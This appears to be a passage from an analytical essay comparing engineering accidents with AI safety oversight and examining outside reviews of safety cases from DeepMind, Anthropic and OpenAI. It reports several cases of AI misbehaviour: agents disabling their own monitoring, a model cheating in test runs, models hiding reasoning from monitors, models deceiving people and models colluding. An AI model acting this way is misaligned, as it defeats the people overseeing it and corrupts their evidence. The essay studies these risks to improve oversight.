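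On 15 July 2022, people inside Titan and in a boat nearby heard a loud bang as the submersible came up from dive 80. The sensors recorded a burst of noise and a sudden change in the strain on the hull. After looking at the data, Rush told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." OceanGate plotted strain against time, which made it hard to compare dives. The NTSB's plots of strain against depth clearly showed that the hull's response near the surface had changed on later dives. The investigators concluded that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately after dive 80.

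The sensors on OceanGate's submersible had recorded signs of hull damage 11 months before the implosion, and a competent outside analyst could have found them. The hull suffered more damage later, from an unknown cause. OceanGate had stored it outdoors for part of the winter and then towed it about 2,900 miles across open ocean, but the monitoring system worked only during dives.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) lists "excessive reliance" on the monitoring system among the main causes of the Titan submersible's implosion, together with OceanGate's failure to analyse the data properly. The investigators considered the deaths preventable. They found that Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, could ignore inspections and data analysis because the company had no third-party oversight and too few experienced staff. The Jerusalem Post reports that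 Rush had also set all the alert thresholds himself.

OceanGate fired its director of marine operations in 2018, days after he reported flaws in the first hull. In 2019, it fired its first director of engineering soon after he refused to approve an expedition in that hull, which had cracked.

It is less certain what a classification society would have done. The NTSB knew of no recognised standard specifically for carbon-fibre hulls of this kind, so inspectors would have had to judge a new technology without one. They would still have seen the plans and tests, and could have refused to class the vessel until OceanGate had tested a hull of the final type to destruction.

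### A protection that trapped the rescuers

After the attacks of September 2001, airlines installed cockpit doors strong enough to keep out hijackers. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Crew members could normally open the door with an emergency code, but a pilot inside could override the code in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal it. French investigators found that nobody could have got through the door before the crash.

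The cockpit door worked as its designers intended, but they had assumed that the dangerous person would be outside. The accident is an example of Perrow and Sagan's warning that a new safety device can create new dangers. It does not show that strong doors were a mistake, because they may have deterred hijackings. European regulators responded by recommending that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, to protect against the danger that the door had made worse.

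### How far the comparison with AI goes

Engineers could specify what the older systems were supposed to do. The Therac-25's turntable had three correct positions, and Titan's hull had to withstand a known pressure. A separate device could check the turntable's position independently of the rest of the machine. Some of Porter's actions can be checked in a similar way, and the bank's list of approved accounts works like an interlock for payments. But Porter's behaviour is learned, and no simple switch could detect whether it has given a customer harmful advice.

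An AI agent may also interfere with its own safeguards, whereas carbon fibre does not hide its cracks and a faulty sensor does not change another sensor's reading to match its own. Boeing could therefore make MCAS much safer by comparing two sensors that usually fail separately. But if Porter can alter the records that two monitors read, their agreement is little evidence that it is behaving safely. In this respect, the OpenAI agents that disabled their own monitoring were more like the Germanwings co-pilot than a broken part, whatever their reasons. Duplicating a safeguard may thus help less against a capable agent than against mechanical faults.

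AI developers can attack a copy of a model thousands of times without losing the model, whereas OceanGate would have had to destroy an expensive hull to learn how it failed. A lack of hostile testing is therefore harder to excuse in AI, although a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### What accidents cannot show

Accident reports, like reports of AI incidents, leave out the systems that did not fail, so they can make a common practice look dangerous. If 90 per cent of manufacturers relied on one protection and adding others made no difference, about 90 per cent of accidents would still involve a single protection. A reader of the reports might wrongly conclude that relying on one protection causes accidents.

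Comparisons between similar systems are better evidence. The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 shared a software error, but only the Therac-25, which lacked the Therac-20's interlocks, injured people. This strongly suggests that the interlocks mattered, although the machines also differed in other ways. The nine other deep-diving submersibles are a weaker comparison, because they differed from Titan in more than outside review, and a list of vessels does not show how often each one dived.

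Reliance on one protection only partly explains these accidents. Leveson and Turner warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. AECL also documented its software poorly, gave operators cryptic error messages and failed to follow up reports of injuries. On Titan, another set of sensors might have achieved little if Rush had also set their thresholds and interpreted their readings.

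### Lessons that still apply

Whatever the machine, a developer should find out what a protection has been stopping before removing it. Suppose Porter has worked for a year without a theft, and Larkfield wants to drop the bank's list of approved accounts. If the list stopped 40 fraudulent payments that the filter had allowed, the good record is due to the list. Larkfield can learn this only if it logs every time one layer stops something another missed. The same applies to a company moving a model out of its sandbox.

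An alarm's limits also need to be based on evidence from the system it monitors. OceanGate took its warning limits from hulls built differently, and Larkfield would repeat the mistake if it tuned its monitor on the first Porter and left the settings unchanged for the second. If the second Porter wrote down less of its reasoning, the monitor might raise fewer alarms even if it behaved worse than the first.

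A backup has to be separate from whatever it backs up. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. An emergency stop for Porter would have the same weakness if it ran on a server that Porter could reconfigure.

The 737 MAX shows how much can depend on a manufacturer's judgment of how bad a failure would be. Boeing underrated the danger of an MCAS failure, so the function was required to have less protection and received less scrutiny. AI companies make a similar judgment when they decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold, since many of their strictest safeguards apply only above it. An outside reviewer should therefore examine that decision first, then the safeguards. The reviewer should also have access to the developer's raw test results, because the FAA relied on Boeing's own account and so could not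 correct Boeing's mistake.

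## What outside reviewers found, and what the law now requires

Outside reviewers have examined safety arguments from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. In several cases they agreed that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe but found that the developer had not given enough evidence to show it. They also found doubtful assumptions that extra safeguards would not have corrected. The reviewers always depended on what the developer chose to publish or show them.

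### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. DeepMind made an inability argument, so it did not have to show that the model's goals were good. The argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and the setting it is running in.
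2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm in this setting, even if it were misaligned.

For the first step, DeepMind argued in part that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. For the second step, it ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

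The argument still holds if the second step is wrong and the model has one of the two abilities, but it fails if the first step is wrong. Suppose the first step has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, each set of tests has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, and these chances are independent. The chance that the argument fails is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 20.8 per cent. Perfect tests of both abilities would reduce it only to 20 per cent.

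Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Each read the case alone before the group discussed it, to avoid groupthink. They then looked for routes to severe harm, tried to find a fault in every step, and wrote three counter-cases arguing that DeepMind had not proved its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who write a case for their own product.

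Bloomfield helped develop the team's method, Assurance 2.0, so the team had firm views about what a good safety case looks like. But many of their doubts arose during the first read-through, before they began the structured analysis. They also praised DeepMind for a clear argument, thoughtful tests and unusual openness about its weak points.

### What the safety case left undefined

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and had left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers needed a threshold to test the claim, so they chose to count as severe any single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

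DeepMind also did not define the system it was vouching for. Readers could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory, monitors and human supervisors. The reviewers described the system themselves, listing eleven components, and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The other components matter because they can supply abilities that the language model lacks. A model that cannot work out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions. The software that runs it as an agent may also combine steps that look harmless individually.

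The setting was also unclear, because "internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Google Cloud. DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers warned that during that time DeepMind's engineers would be working to improve planning and awareness of context, because these abilities make a model more useful.

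DeepMind's main claim was broader than its argument. It claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, but its argument was about severe harm through scheming. The claim also covers harm without any secrecy. For example, an employee might give a coding agent too much access, and the agent might submit a faulty change that a reviewer approves. DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness would not rule this out.

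The reviewers found many of the tests repetitive or uninformative. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They considered two of the five stealth tests informative, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to get past a monitor. They judged that the results together moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the specific skills tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

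### Whether the counterexamples succeed

The first step of DeepMind's argument depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" for this in its diagram, but the reviewers found only a short analogy and responded with two incidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

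The CrowdStrike outage disproves the premise as DeepMind worded it, because people working under ordinary oversight caused severe harm. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it is not a counterexample by their definition. It does show how quickly one mistake can spread.

Both incidents are weaker evidence against a claim about scheming, because they were accidents and do not show that ordinary oversight would miss someone trying to cause harm. A company that sends out thousands of updates may let a disastrous one through by chance, but a saboteur has to produce one on purpose, get it approved and hide its purpose.

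The incidents still weaken DeepMind's argument, because in both cases a single accepted change did the harm almost at once. A scheming model would have to hide its intention only until the change took effect, which takes some stealth, but perhaps less than the most skilled people have. A model may also get many more chances than a person. If each attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, someone who tried ten times would almost certainly fail, while a model with a million opportunities would succeed about ten times, unless somebody recognised its failures as sabotage and stopped it.

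The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. This was deliberate deception by a fairly junior employee under ordinary oversight. DeepMind could answer that Kerviel was unusually good at hiding, which would fit its premise, and nobody can settle the point without a precise definition of "top human-level stealth".

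The counterexamples therefore refute DeepMind's main claim. They also weaken its narrower claim about scheming, because they show that DeepMind has not justified its threshold for stealth and has probably set it too high. They do not show that a model with no stealth could carry out a scheme.

DeepMind had the chance to comment on a draft of the review, and the published version contains no rebuttal. It had already raised several of the same doubts in its paper. It noted that AI systems may act faster than people, have more opportunities to do harm and receive weaker oversight, and that a model might deliberately fail the tests. It still expected its case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

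DeepMind's best defence may be that it wrote its safety case as a research paper. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a release decision, though they could not tell whether the company had used it to make one. They acknowledged that the case's gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much closer access to Anthropic than Barrett and colleagues had to DeepMind. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received an unredacted draft, an unredacted internal critique and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It could also question Anthropic staff in writing and in calls. The review took about ten weeks.

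METR began by sending Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the safety argument might depend on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down deceptive or otherwise misaligned reasoning. Such penalties can hide the reasoning from monitors. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

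METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main disagreement was that it thought the model could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it out. It also thought Anthropic had underestimated how much the model's ability to recognise tests could distort the results. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After both sides revised their documents, 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained.

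The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major objections: Anthropic had not analysed how often the model recognised the alignment tests as artificial, and had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

Anthropic's main evidence for that limit was a survey of 16 employees. At first, three thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools, and two thought it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do this within three months, even with better tools. METR could not tell how much pressure the five had felt, and doubted that a small survey would reliably detect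 a dangerous new ability.

In its own tests of what the models could do, METR also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor in 5, although it had not checked the two in the same way. METR took such behaviour as a sign that Anthropic's alignment assessment might have missed other problems. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of its coding tool instead of 10 per cent. It also recommended using several different language models for important checks, in case one model colluded with another or missed something important. Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections.

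In May 2026, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own test results. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

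METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time, though its detailed criticisms suggest that it was not simply approving whatever it received. A more serious problem is that in both 2026 reviews METR drew confidence from the model's record after release, which nobody has when deciding whether to release it. METR officially began the first of these reviews six days after Opus 4.6 came out, so its findings could not delay that release, though they could improve later reports.

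### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

Two evaluators, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Their project was separate from the Hugging Face investigation. They examined the monitoring system as it had been up to 21 July, though OpenAI was already expanding it during their review.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the review. The evaluators could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, where the evaluators used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

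The evaluators found several weaknesses in the monitoring and in the limits on what agents could do, and OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affect its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. They expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

This kind of access allows people to check how a safeguard works as well as how a model behaves. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) explained why that will become more important. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which models tried to deceive people or hide evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model showed far less of this, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Testing a model before release cannot rule that out, so an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

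### What a review adds that another safeguard does not

A review can reveal that several safeguards depend on the same false premise, though it can't itself stop an attack that gets past them, as another safeguard might. METR's question about training pressure is the clearest example. Anthropic's monitors and alignment tests both used the model's written reasoning, so a second monitor that used the same reasoning would have had the same weakness.

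OpenAI has had the same problem as Anthropic. It discovered that it had accidentally graded its models' written reasoning during training. OpenAI analysed the effects itself and let Redwood Research, an outside organisation, check the analysis. Redwood mostly agreed with it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

A rough calculation shows how much a review could be worth. Let d be the probability that a shared premise is false, and q the probability that reviewers would discover this if it were. If they never reject a true premise and they find nothing wrong, the remaining doubt is:

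d(1 − q) / (1 − dq)

With d = 0.05 and q = 0.5, a clean review lowers the doubt from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. Adding another safeguard that relied on the same premise would leave it at 5 per cent. If the reviewers saw so little that q was only 0.1, a clean review would lower the doubt only to about 4.5 per cent. A favourable report is therefore weak evidence unless the reviewers had a good chance of finding the problem.

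Reviewers with different backgrounds also find different problems. METR's staff, who specialise in AI models, concentrated on whether tests and surveys supported Anthropic's claims. Barrett's team, which included experts in safety engineering, asked what the system was, who would use it and how bad a failure could be. If Larkfield hired only AI specialists to review Porter, they might share the assumptions of its own staff.

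### What limits a reviewer

When OpenAI announced its four outside assessors in November 2026, critics objected to the limits on the assessors' access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI gets to approve the members of many of the assessors' teams. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes come largely from the companies' own announcements.

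Some of these restrictions are reasonable, because a developer has to protect its model weights and trade secrets, and thieves could also reach them through an evaluator's laptop. But a developer that chooses which employees reviewers interview can steer a review even if it withholds no documents. METR tried to avoid this in 2025 by asking for private interviews with Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to METR's checklist. It had interviewed only one by the time it published.

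Confidentiality agreements also affect what the public learns. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It did not, and it allowed METR to tell the public that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if no review had appeared. Without that permission, a developer could block unfavourable reviews without the public knowing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers all four companies, but METR says this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

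Apollo has somewhat better terms than the evaluators who worked at OpenAI in July, because it is allowed to explain how any removals affect its conclusions. But it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi notes that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

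Outside reviewers often have very little time. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6 before release, and its American counterpart had a week. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it would have needed significant time to develop the experiments. That was better than giving an opinion it could not support, but it left the public without an assessment from Apollo. By comparison, Barrett's team spent about four person-months on a single round of comments on one published argument.

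A fee can make a reviewer reluctant to upset a client. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though some have given it free use of their models. Even an unpaid reviewer depends on a developer's goodwill to be invited back. Goodfire has a more direct conflict. It will use its own software to help OpenAI debug its models and improve their alignment, which may well make them safer but also makes Goodfire a poor judge of the result. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

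Few organisations have the skills for this work. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, helped investigate the Hugging Face breach and is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If one of METR's methods were flawed, several companies could receive the same false reassurance.

Reviewers also depend heavily on evidence the developer produced. METR could not directly verify the figures Anthropic gave it on how much more computing power went into training Claude Opus 4 than earlier models. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had so many records to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. An outside review done largely by AI may repeat the mistakes of the developer's AI monitors.

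### Laws and promises

Some government and company arrangements require outside review, while others offer legal protection in return for it, regulate the auditors, or rely on a company's word. The entries for the California bills SB 813 and AB 1405 describe the versions introduced in 2025.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | What they may see | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | The model, including a version with few safeguards | Companies that sign the code |
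| California SB 53 | Anyone the developer chooses, or nobody | Whatever the developer allows | Large developers, which must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| California SB 813 | Private organisations approved by the state's attorney general | What the organisation requires for certification | Developers that choose to seek certification |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors registered with a state agency | Mainly a matter for the auditor and client | Auditors |
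| White House accord | Outside auditors | Safety controls | Nobody, in law |
| OpenAI's agreements | METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire | Selected models, data, code and staff | The parties, on terms that differ between assessors |
| Anthropic's pledge | Evaluators working inside the company | What an employee could see | Nobody, in law |

The EU code of practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. They agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and still cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter while there are so few qualified evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act.

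The Act also gives the European Commission's AI Office powers that a private reviewer lacks. The Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to source code. The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that refuses to sign the code of practice can therefore still face outside examination if the Office decides to use its powers.

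Under SB 813 as introduced, a certified developer would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage caused by its AI. This would have given developers a reason to seek review without forcing them to. It could also have led certifiers to compete for customers by being lenient, and an injured person would have found it harder to win compensation if the certifier had missed something. AB 1405, which dealt with the quality of auditors, would have made them register before carrying out certain audits and given the public a way to report misconduct.

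A legal duty to obtain a review can also produce what safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues use the term for safety cases that merely confirm a decision the company has already made. A law that requires a report but sets no minimum for access or time could have this effect, because a three-day review would meet the requirement just as fully as a three-month one.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors are part of how it is meeting its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

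The agreements provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised on 12 September, when he said OpenAI would match a pledge by Anthropic. In November, OpenAI offered access to "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. thezvi hopes this first phase will lead to the fuller access Altman promised, but nobody can enforce that promise.

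A lawsuit may force a company to reveal more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest that description. Unlike OpenAI's invited assessors, the state can ask a court to order the company to hand over documents and make employees testify.
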